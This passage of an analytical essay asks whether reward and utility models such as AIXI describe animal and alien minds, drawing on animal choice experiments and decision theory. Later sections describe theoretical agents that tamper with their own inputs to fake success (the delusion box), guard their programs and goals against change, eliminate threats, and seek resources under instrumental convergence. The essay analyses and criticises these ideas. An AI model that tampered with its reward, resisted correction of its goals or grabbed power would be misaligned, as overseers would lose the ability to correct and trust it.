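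All of this evidence is limited as a guide to alien minds because people wrote the text, took the photographs and chose what to put in the captions. Photographs reflect human eyesight and interests. People take far more pictures of dogs than of soil, for example. Two networks could therefore agree because both learned the structure of reality, or because both learned how humans describe it. A better test would compare networks trained on, say, the echoes a bat hears and the chemicals an ant detects, with no human labels to connect them, although humans would still have designed the networks.

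### Distinctions that humans lack

Pierucci and colleagues consider the opposite possibility, that a language model uses distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. This is a stronger claim than that a model has superhuman abilities or unfamiliar goals, which we could still describe. A xeno-representation also differs from an idea that no human would have thought of but that we could understand once it was explained.

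Pierucci and colleagues start with a counting argument. A human language allows infinitely many finite descriptions, but one could list them all. An idealised network whose internal values vary continuously has more possible properties than any list can hold, so most of those properties have no description. The argument is sound but proves little about minds, because it applies equally to the possible positions of a doorknob. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any of these indescribable properties is an empirical question.

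One proposal for investigating xeno-representations separates locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers have done both in some cases. For example, they found a pattern of activity in language models associated with refusing requests, and when they removed it, the models refused much less often. With a xeno-representation, researchers could find the pattern, switch it on and off and measure the effects, but still be unable to explain what it represents. One method translates a network's activity into ordinary language and then tries to reconstruct the activity from the words. Researchers could look for xeno-representations in the activity it consistently fails to reconstruct, although a failure could also mean that the translation was poor.

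A missing word does not prove that a concept is missing. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, but English speakers can see the difference too. Showing that humans could not form a concept, however long they worked with it, would take much more evidence. Pierucci and colleagues propose a programme for finding such concepts but have not yet established a case. Convergence between networks would not settle whether humans can form a concept either, because two AI systems could independently arrive at the same distinction and humans might still not understand it.

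We might have only an extraterrestrial's behaviour to study. Richens and colleagues' method can recover a model from behaviour, but the observer has to set goals in terms of states that both sides can recognise. If the alien chose berries by a property we could not detect, we could not set it a goal involving that property. We would probably conclude it was choosing among identical berries at random.

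## Reward and utility: do other minds pursue one measurable goal?

An agent that knows exactly what every button does still has no reason to press one unless it prefers some results to others. AIXI gets all its preferences from a single number, the reward.

This is a lot to assume about an animal. The number would have to cover food, water, safety and offspring, so each would be worth a definite amount of the others. AIXI receives the number from outside, but an animal's surroundings don't supply one, so its own body would have to produce it. AIXI also adds up its rewards, so in the simplest version of the model, ten rewards of 0.1 are worth as much as one reward of 1, whenever they come.

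### Preferences that fit a single number

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave four conditions, or axioms, under which a single number can represent a creature's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates some of these axioms with a choice between an apple, a banana and chocolate.

- Completeness: given any two options, the creature either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
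- Transitivity: if it prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, it prefers an apple to chocolate.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same coin toss for a banana or chocolate, however biased the coin is.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.

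Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the preferred option. The continuity axiom lets us assign the numbers. If the apple has a utility of 1 and the chocolate 0, and the creature thinks a banana is just as good as a 30 per cent chance of an apple and a 70 per cent chance of chocolate, then the banana has a utility of 0.3. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theorem gives no way to compare how much a bird and a person value the same fruit.

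The usual argument for obeying the axioms is that others can exploit a creature that doesn't. Suppose a creature prefers berries to nuts, nuts to seeds, and seeds to berries, and will pay one coin for any swap it likes. It starts with berries and 30 coins and meets a trader.

1. The trader offers seeds for the berries and a coin. The creature accepts and has 29 coins left.
2. The trader offers nuts for the seeds and a coin, which leaves 28.
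3. The trader offers berries for the nuts and a coin, which leaves 27.

The creature has its berries back but is three coins poorer, and after ten rounds it has no coins left. Economists call this a money pump. No utility function fits the creature's preferences, because berries would need a higher utility than nuts, nuts than seeds, and seeds than berries.

The money pump works only if the trader knows the creature's preferences and the creature never notices the pattern. Wild animals rarely meet such traders, so the argument seems more convincing for a species that trades than for one that forages alone. It also supports completeness less than transitivity, because a creature with no preference between two very different things can refuse to swap them. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers consider incomparable, and note that the mathematician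 Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness in 1962.

### When a goal can become a reward

A utility function can rank whole lives, whereas AIXI receives a reward at each time step. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues set out to establish exactly when this is true.

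With the four axioms alone, it is true in a trivial sense. The reward for each new event can be the amount by which it changes the utility of the creature's history so far. But calculating that reward may require a complete memory of the creature's life. For the reward to depend only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which concerns time. Take any two futures and add the same experience to the start of both. The strength of the creature's preference between them may shrink, but only by a factor that depends on the added experience, and the preference may not reverse. The utility then has the form

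$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t is the added experience, h is the history that follows it, r is the reward and γ is a factor between 0 and 1. If γ is always 1, the rewards simply add up. If it is a constant below 1, later rewards count for less. Bowling and colleagues proved that the five axioms are both necessary and sufficient. The reward can come from a designer, or the agent can calculate it from its own observations, so a reward from outside is not essential.

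A taste for variety violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a creature wants nuts after eating berries, and berries after eating nuts. Changing the first meal reverses its preference about the second. If every berry had one fixed reward and every nut another, the best plan would be to eat only whichever had the higher reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) describes tasks that no reward of this kind can express, and gives algorithms that efficiently identify them. An easy remedy for the creature above is to let it sense what it ate last or which nutrient it lacks. A nut can then bring a high reward when the creature is short of fat and a low one otherwise. So whether a goal fits the reward hypothesis can depend on what a creature can sense about itself.

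A strict limit on danger causes a different problem. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible but always prefers a plan with at most a 2 per cent risk of death to one above that limit.

| Plan | Expected food | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Near meadow | 5 | 2% |
| Far meadow | 8 | 3% |
| Toss a coin between the near meadow and staying home | 2.5 | 1% |
| Toss a coin between the far meadow and staying home | 4 | 1.5% |

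The animal prefers the near meadow to the far one, but it prefers the coin toss that includes the far meadow to the one that includes the near meadow, because both tosses are within its risk limit. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. An animal that treated each percentage point of risk as equal to losing four units of food would prefer the near meadow and also the toss that includes it. Food and risk do trade off in this way in evolution, because food and survival both affect how many offspring an animal leaves. But an animal could still follow a fixed risk limit because it is simpler.

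Bowling and colleagues also consider the objection that people often violate the axioms. They reply that a goal is distinct from behaviour, so a person can have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on a creature that cannot tell us its goals, because we can observe only its behaviour.

### AIXI without a reward channel

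*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to agents without a reward channel. The environment returns only observations, and a utility function assigns a number to every possible history of actions and observations. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under the universal prior. Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which the utility is the discounted sum of rewards. The extension also covers agents proposed by Laurent Orseau, whose goal is to explore and acquire knowledge for its own sake.

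The utility function must be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility as precisely as one likes. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t, and nothing if it never presses. It earns 0.9 by waiting until cycle 10 and 0.99 by waiting until cycle 100. Pressing one cycle later always earns more, so no policy is best. The condition also excludes a goal such as having a line of descendants that never dies out, since no finite stretch of history can confirm it. Wyeth and Hutter must also decide how to value histories that might break off, for example by treating missing probability as a chance of death.

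This extension makes AIXI a better candidate for a general model of minds, because it no longer needs an outside source of reward or a simple sum of rewards. But the extension allows any continuous utility function, so any policy that involves no chance, such as always sitting still, can count as maximizing utility. For any such policy, we can define a utility function that gives 1/2 if the creature's first action matches the policy, 1/4 if its second does, 1/8 if its third does, and so on. This function is continuous, and a creature that follows the policy gets the highest possible utility in any environment that does not break off.

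If any utility function is allowed, a stone perfectly maximises one that rewards lying still. The choice of reference machine could already make AIXI imitate a creature that sits on a rock all its life, and a free choice of utility function does the same without an unusual prior. The claim that another mind maximises utility is informative about its behaviour only if we restrict what the utility can depend on.

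### Hummingbirds, slime moulds and worms

Biologists often assume that the value of a food depends on the food itself and not on what else is available. Adding a worse option should then not change the preference between the others. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom.

Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, tested it on 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in the Canadian Rockies. The birds drank sugar water from small wells in a plastic plate, with coloured rings marking each kind of "flower". One kind held more liquid and another held sweeter liquid. Some trials included a decoy that was worse than the sweet flower in both volume and sweetness, but sweeter than the large one. The table gives the average share of each bird's last 100 visits.

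| Flower | Volume (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gain (joules per second) | Visits with two kinds | Visits with three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 45 | 30% | 92.0 | 59% | 54% |
| Sweet | 15 | 40% | 81.9 | 41% | 28% |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 | – | 17% |

The decoy took most of its visits from the sweet flower. If it had taken them from both flowers in proportion to their original shares, the large flower would have kept about 49 per cent of all visits and the sweet one about 34 per cent. The large flower's share of visits to the original two flowers rose from 59 to 66 per cent, a statistically significant change. Seven birds visited one of the original flowers more often after the decoy was added, even though some of their visits now went to the decoy.

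The direction of the shift was a surprise because people given a similar choice tend to move towards the option that beats the decoy in every respect, which here was the sweet flower. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have attended mainly to volume, which varied much more than sweetness. The decoy resembles the sweet flower in volume, so it would then draw visits away from that flower. This would not explain why some birds visited an original flower more often than before. A follow-up, *Context-dependent foraging decisions in rufous hummingbirds* (2003), reports results similar to those for humans.

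The shift did the birds no obvious harm. Weighted by visits, the average energy rate of the two original flowers rose slightly, from about 87.9 to 88.5 joules per second. Bateson and colleagues stress that the effect was not large and that the birds ranked the flowers by energy gain in both treatments. The birds differ from AIXI more in continuing to visit the worse flowers than in this shift. An agent that was sure which flower was best would visit only that kind, unless it expected the contents to change.

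Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman ran a similar test on an organism with no brain. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that spreads towards food. Bright light damages it, so they offered it a choice between food with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and food with 5 per cent in the light. Yong's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* reports that the slime moulds chose each about equally often. When Latty and Beekman added a 1 per cent source in the dark, about 80 per cent chose the 3 per cent source and about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent source. This shift of about 30 percentage points is much larger than the hummingbirds' 7. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the effect in slime moulds that the researchers had starved.

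*Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015), a later review, concludes that organisms with and without neurons compare options with each other instead of valuing each one independently. If so, the tendency may not depend on having a brain, and we might expect it in life beyond Earth. The evidence for this is weak, however, because bees, birds and slime moulds share an ancestor and experimenters have tested only a few species.

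*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) explains how the slime mould could behave like this without comparing anything. When part of it finds food, more fluid flows through the tubes that lead there, which thicken and carry still more fluid. In the paper's mathematical model, the strength of feedback that gives the best decisions depends on the number of options, so a slime mould with a fixed feedback strength will change its preferences when a new option appears. *Temnothorax* ant colonies use weaker feedback when looking for a new nest, and their preferences remain stable in some of the same tests.

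*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports a cycle of preferences in worms. They preferred the odour of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group can show such a cycle even if each worm's preferences are consistent, but the researchers ruled out this explanation. They also adjusted the doses until the cycle was robust, so worms may rarely show one in the soil.

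Other animals have passed similar tests. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* reports no violations of transitivity when mice chose between rewards that differed in volume or probability. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that male flies ranked different lines of females in a consistent order, and that their choices led to more offspring. The mice had an easier task than the hummingbirds, because their options differed in only one respect at a time. Creatures may be less consistent when they have to weigh volume against sweetness, or food against light, and a single measure of value would be most useful in those cases.

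### When inconsistency pays

Someone might prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. This isn't irrational, since the person is less hungry by the end. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) discusses this example and argues that in some experiments, animals' choices seem inconsistent because their hunger differs. Unlike people, who can read about their options, animals have to try them, and trying a poor option can leave them hungrier.

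They tested this with starlings, which chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. When the birds had less food overall, they preferred the larger meal more strongly, even with no decoy. The researchers then trained two groups of six birds with two decoys, one of which provided more energy. In one group, preferences tended to differ depending on the decoy, although the result just missed statistical significance. The other group received extra food to cancel the difference in energy, and its preferences did not detectably change. A test on six birds could easily miss a small effect, but the pattern fits the explanation. Hunger could also have affected the hummingbirds, which made about one visit in six to the low-energy decoy.

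*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) shows that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, because its current options affect what it can expect later. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* describes a case in which the best choices form a cycle.

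For example, suppose an animal has two minutes left to feed. Food A provides 2 units of energy and takes one minute to eat, B provides 3 units and also takes one minute, and C provides 4 units but takes two minutes. Any food the animal passes over disappears. If B is missing at the start, it always appears after a minute, but A and C never appear late.

| Foods on offer | Energy from each choice | Best choice |
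|---|---|---|
| A and B | A gives 2, B gives 3 | B |
| B and C | B gives 3, C gives 4 | C |
| A and C | A, followed by B, gives 5, C gives 4 | A |

The animal prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and gets as much food as possible every time. The cycle disappears if we describe its options more fully. It is choosing between A followed by B (which it values at 5), C alone (4), B alone (3) and A alone (2). *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the result, likewise attributes apparent violations to oversimplified descriptions of the options.

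This reply is useful only when it leads to a new prediction. If researchers may redescribe the options after every awkward result, no behaviour will ever count against the model, just as nothing counts against the claim that a stone maximises the utility of lying still. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston's explanation implies that the cycle should fade if animals have time to learn that missing foods never return. Schuck-Paim and colleagues ran this kind of test with hunger, and the effect disappeared as they had predicted.

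Maximisation therefore remains a testable hypothesis when biologists specify in advance what an animal maximises and which facts about its state and future matter. In the hummingbird experiment, energy gain correctly predicted how the birds ranked the flowers but not the effect of the decoy. For the worms, an explanation based on future options would have to account for why the cycle appears at certain doses. Interactions between the odours inside single sensory neurons seem a more natural explanation.

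### Maximisers and creatures of habit

In the theory of ecological rationality, how rational a decision rule is depends on how well it works in the environment where a creature evolved or learned it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer studies simple rules, which he calls heuristics, to find where each one succeeds and fails. A rule can be ecologically rational and still break the axioms in a laboratory.

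*Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) describes an experiment in which starlings chose between options with different chances of food. After some choices, a signal showed whether food was coming, but the birds could do nothing with this information. The starlings preferred the informative option even though it gave food less often. The preference was strong when the signal came just after the choice and did not appear when the signal came just before the outcome.

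Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the fact that such information is usually useful in the wild. A predator that knows its prey will escape can abandon the chase. Suppose each attempt takes 2 seconds to start and another 10 to finish, and that an informative option succeeds 20 per cent of the time and an uninformative one 50 per cent.

| Situation | Meals per minute, informative option | Meals per minute, uninformative option |
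|---|---|---|
| The bird must wait after bad news | 1 | 2.5 |
| The bird can leave after bad news | 3 | 2.5 |

In the second row, four out of five attempts end after 2 seconds, so an average attempt with the informative option takes only 4 seconds. A habit of choosing early information would therefore gain food in the wild but lose food in the laboratory.

An agent trying to maximise its food would eventually learn that the information was useless in the experiment and choose the option that gave more food. The starlings apparently follow a habit that used to work. Male jewel beetles also court beer bottles, which a beetle trying to maximise its number of offspring would give up doing. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose habits led to more offspring, but it did not give their descendants a wish to have as many as possible.

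In familiar surroundings, a maximiser and a creature with well-adapted habits may behave the same way. Male fruit flies, for example, might choose the females that give them the most offspring without any representation of offspring. To tell the two apart, researchers have to expose the creature to conditions its ancestors never met and see whether its behaviour adjusts. An alien species that had recently transformed its planet would live in such conditions all the time. To predict its behaviour, we might need to know more about its ancestors' environment than about what would benefit it now.

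Artificial minds raise a similar question. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the most advanced AI systems are trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, although reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards, still plays an important role. A reward can explain why training produced a system that behaves in a certain way, even if the system isn't trying to get that reward.

### Active inference

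The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues have developed a rival general account of purposeful behaviour called active inference. In place of a reward, the agent has a probability distribution over the observations it expects to make as the kind of creature it is. A fish expects to be in water and a lizard expects to be warm. The agent then acts to make its observations fit these expectations. In a common version of the theory, it chooses the policy π with the lowest expected free energy:

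$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}\bigl[Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,P(o)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\bigl[H[P(o \mid s)]\bigr]$$

The first term measures how far Q(o | π), the distribution of observations o that the agent predicts under the policy π, is from P(o), the distribution it prefers. The second term is the average uncertainty about what the agent will observe in each state s of the world, so the agent avoids places where its senses are unreliable. AIXI would avoid such places only if they reduced its expected reward.

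Active inference and reward maximisation can lead to different choices. Suppose a lizard's preferred distribution is 90 per cent warm and 10 per cent cold. One rock is always warm, while another is warm nine times out of ten. The lizard's senses are reliable, so the second term is zero. The unpredictable rock matches the preferred distribution and has an expected free energy of 0, while the always-warm rock scores about 0.11. An active inference agent would choose the unpredictable rock because its score is lower. A reward maximiser that gets any more reward from warmth than from cold would choose the always-warm rock. If the preferred distribution is instead 99.9 per cent warm, the unpredictable rock scores about 0.37 and the always-warm rock about 0.001, so both agents would choose the always-warm rock.

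Critics have asked why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't stay in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Defenders answer that most creatures expect to eat and move around, so a dark room would soon surprise them. This answer is reasonable, but it means that a creature's expectations serve as its goals. We can also turn any set of rewards into a preferred distribution by making the probability of each observation proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. For two observations with rewards of 1 and 0, the preferred probabilities are about 73 and 27 per cent.

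Active inference seems a more natural description of creatures that have to keep their temperature or water balance within limits. But it still reduces the agent's goals to a single quantity, and its preferred distribution is as easy to adjust after the fact as a utility function. A biologist who saw a lizard choose the unpredictable rock could explain the choice by a preference for being warm 90 per cent of the time, or by a reward for occasional cooling. To decide between these explanations, the biologist would have to measure the lizard's preferences in one setting and use them to predict its choices in another.

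## What the model predicts about survival, resources and self-deception

With the right utility function, AIXI can imitate any creature, including one that sits still all its life. To predict what a mind with unknown goals will do, we therefore need to find behaviour that serves many goals. Staying alive and acquiring resources are the usual candidates, but some agents of AIXI's type would fake success instead of achieving it, and some would choose to die.

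### Four agents and a delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four agents that learn and plan as AIXI does but have different aims.

- The reward-seeking agent is ordinary AIXI. It wants the highest total reward over a fixed number of future steps.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value.
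- The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant date.

Each agent then gets a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's senses. With every action, the agent also writes a program for the box, which can change whatever the world sends. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. It represents any way for the agent to manipulate its own inputs directly, such as tampering with the hardware that delivers its reward.

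The reward-seeking agent sets the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. It need not be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, it will use the box by the time its confidence passes 1/(2 − r). This threshold is about 67 per cent for an average reward of 0.5 and about 91 per cent for 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well may wait longer before using the box.

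The goal-seeking agent uses the box because faking its goal is usually quicker than achieving it. Suppose its goal is to see a ripe orchard. Growing one takes ten steps, but producing a convincing series of false images takes three. If each step of delay halves the value of success, the false images are worth 128 times as much as the real orchard. The agent will therefore try them even if it thinks the box has only a 1 per cent chance of working. The prediction-seeking agent sets the box to show something it can predict perfectly, such as an endless row of zeros.

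The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the delusion box alone, because it would learn nothing about the world from observations produced by its own program. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect a version that must learn its environment to behave similarly.

The word "delusion" suits some of these agents better than others. The reward-seeking agent changes only its reward and can still see the world. It isn't mistaken about anything, because its only goal is a high reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their view of the world, so they can no longer see what is happening in it.

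Animals can be vulnerable to similar shortcuts. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. The rats' ancestors had never been exposed to electrodes, so natural selection had no chance to remove this weakness. An alien species might discover a similar weakness in itself once it understood its own brain.

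An agent whose goal concerns the world itself would have much less reason to deceive itself. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent should calculate its utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. An agent that wanted an orchard to exist would know that showing itself false images of trees wouldn't create one. This works only if the model is accurate. Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer, which he considers a simpler problem than self-deception.

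### Mortal agents

So far, the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite an agent's program, so the agent can in effect die. They also add a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program.

In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like the survival agent. The box can provide full reward at every step, so the agent can lose reward only by losing control of the box. An agent rewarded for winning games would stop trying to win them and work to stay intact instead.

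The prediction-seeking agent needs information to avoid danger, but new information leads it to make wrong predictions. The goal-seeking agent may look for a safe place before it uses the box, or pursue its goal in the real world if that is less dangerous. Ring and Orseau suggest that it could make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. An agent that cares only about its own inputs could therefore still be dangerous to its neighbours. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects itself, since a damaged agent cannot investigate anything, but it has to keep investigating too.

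### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. The probabilities of all next observations can therefore sum to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing part as the probability of the agent's death. If an agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to seeing a red light next and 0.3 to seeing a green one, the remaining 0.1 is the chance that it will never observe or do anything again.

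Nobody has to tell the agent how bad death would be, because missing observations add nothing to the expected reward. The agent therefore behaves as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the other rewards. The table gives an animal's total reward over ten steps in two meadows, before and after we lower every reward by the same amount.

| Option | Original rewards | Each reward lowered by 0.5 | Each reward lowered by 1 |
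|---|---|---|---|
| Rich meadow (0.9 per step) | 9 | 4 | −1 |
| Poor meadow (0.2 per step) | 2 | −3 | −8 |
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both meadows' rewards fall by the same amount, the rich meadow still beats the poor one by seven points, but death moves from last place to first. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, such a shift would not change the agent's preferences. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if no reward is negative and it has something to gain by living. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

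An agent that has to learn about its environment becomes too optimistic about its safety. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one that has a 10 per cent chance of killing it at each step. In the dangerous world, it has about a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps, but if it does survive, it will be about 89 per cent sure that it is in the safe world. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it follows falls towards zero over time, even if the true risk stays high, because only its death could correct the estimate and it cannot learn from dying. AIXI can still believe that it would die if it acted differently, for example by jumping off a cliff.

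Evolved animals have an advantage here, because they can inherit a fear of cliffs without ever having seen a fall.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability corresponds to a real chance of death. A program that stops producing output may be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. The missing probability would then represent ignorance, and a pessimistic agent could assume the worst about whatever it cannot predict. If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst case is zero reward forever, and the agent behaves as it would if it expected to die.

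The two interpretations can lead to different choices when the lowest reward is above zero. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 and a risky one gives 2, but each risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending everything before its reward arrives. The first reward counts at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. Always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 if an ending means death. If an ending means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the risky action is worth 4/3. The agent should choose the safe action under the first interpretation and the risky one under the second, although the probabilities and rewards are the same.

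Wyeth and Hutter also let the utility function assign a value directly to a history that ends. Adding the same amount to every utility then doesn't change the agent's preferences, because the value of death changes by the same amount. This removes the odd effect of the reward range, but whoever specifies the goal must now decide how good or bad death is.

### Means to almost any end

An agent that dies can usually do nothing more for its goal, whatever that goal is. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 used this kind of reasoning to conclude that minds with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Bostrom expects such minds to protect their lives and their current goals, improve their thinking and technology, and acquire resources.

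Bostrom gives the example of an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It can calculate more of them if it continues to exist, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has more matter and energy for building computers. The argument doesn't depend on biology, so it should apply equally to aliens.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. AIXI combines everything it cares about into one number, so it would rob the bank unless the harm to others lowered that number by more than the money raised it.

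In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to make a mathematical case for convergence. Their method is to shuffle the rewards among the states of an environment and count how many arrangements favour each action. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. If we assign three different rewards at random, the best state is in the room two times out of three, so most arrangements favour staying on.

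Thorstad replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the best state is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve. The same counting method now predicts that most agents will choose Dreamland. If one replies that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland's states, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, and the original result is also in doubt. The prediction depends on how someone divides the world into states, much as the universal prior depends on the reference machine.

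The theorem also concerns the best policies for given rewards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the theorem does not show that a policy an agent happens to learn will seek power. An animal that follows old habits, like the starlings that kept choosing useless information, may not do what best serves its goals.

### Expanding civilisations

If most goals favour gathering matter and energy, a long-lived civilisation should eventually spread beyond its own star. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg concluded that a civilisation able to capture most of its star's energy could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. They estimated that the launches would take about six hours of the Sun's output, hence the title. By similar reasoning, civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached us by now. This sharpens the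 Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that intelligent aliens exist and the lack of any sign of them.

These calculations show what a civilisation could do, and instrumental convergence gives it a reason to do so. A weak form of convergence is enough for the argument, because a single expanding civilisation could fill an enormous region. If fifty civilisations each had an independent 10 per cent chance of expanding, the chance that none would expand is only about 1 in 200. However, we can learn more from this about which civilisations we are likely to notice than about how a typical one behaves, since about nine in ten in this example would not expand.

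The chances might not be independent either. If every advanced species learned to control its own rewards, for example, they might all want only enough territory to keep their machines safe. But some might still decide that they had to control their neighbours to be safe.

### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), asks what we could predict about a superintelligence if we knew nothing about its desires. He gives each way the world could go a random value. The values all have the same average, and knowing one doesn't help predict the others.

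Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two options with different consequences, even if one is conquering a planet and the other is growing tomatoes. Gallow finds some weak tendencies when the agent has more options or makes a series of choices.

One tendency is to prefer options that leave less to chance. An option with a certain outcome has a single random value, while a gamble's value is an average of several. Averages tend to be less extreme, so the gamble is less often the best option. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, the agent chooses the least uncertain about 38 per cent of the time and the most uncertain about 29 per cent.

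The agent also tends to keep its options open. Suppose it can take one prize today or wait and choose one of nine others. Today's prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait.

The agent often keeps its desires too. Suppose new desires would lead it to choose A, while its present desires leave it free to choose A or B. It may care whether its desires have changed, so there are three possible outcomes: A with new desires, A with the present ones, and B with the present ones. If the values of these outcomes are drawn from the same distribution, keeping its desires leads to the best one two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue it. This objection seems weaker for an agent like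 AIXI, which judges the future by its present utility function before it acts.

None of these tendencies is a drive to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans start with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Gallow later adds that keeping options open can also leave more to chance, and that he does not know which tendency would prevail.

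Gallow's result for pairs of options is easy to misread. Suppose there are a hundred complete plans, all equally likely to be the best, and 99 of them start with gathering fuel. Although any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, the agent will gather fuel 99 times out of 100. The tendency to keep options open that Gallow describes allows for this. Whether an agent is likely to gather resources therefore depends largely on how often resources make more plans possible than they rule out.

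The random values are also a questionable model of real desires. A creature that likes a world with 1,000 trees will probably also like one with 1,001, but Gallow's method gives the two worlds unrelated values. The desires of most of his agents look like noise, as do most of the rules in the no-free-lunch theorems. Real goals have patterns, which could make resources more or less useful than his model implies.

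### Moderate and extreme resources

Even if nearly every mind wants some resources, it may not want as many as possible. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024) that an action can promote a goal only in comparison with an alternative. Having extreme wealth rather than none would help with almost any goal, but having it rather than moderate wealth would help with far fewer. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum will do as well with one dollar as with a million.

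The example is less convincing for a strict maximiser. A million dollars might slightly increase the chance of finding gum if the shop had run out, and AIXI would accept even a tiny improvement if it had no downside. But collecting a fortune takes time. For Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, the goal's value halves with each step of delay, so a five-step detour divides it by 32. If the agent already has a 10 per cent chance of success, the detour isn't worthwhile even if it makes success certain, unless it also speeds up the rest of the work.

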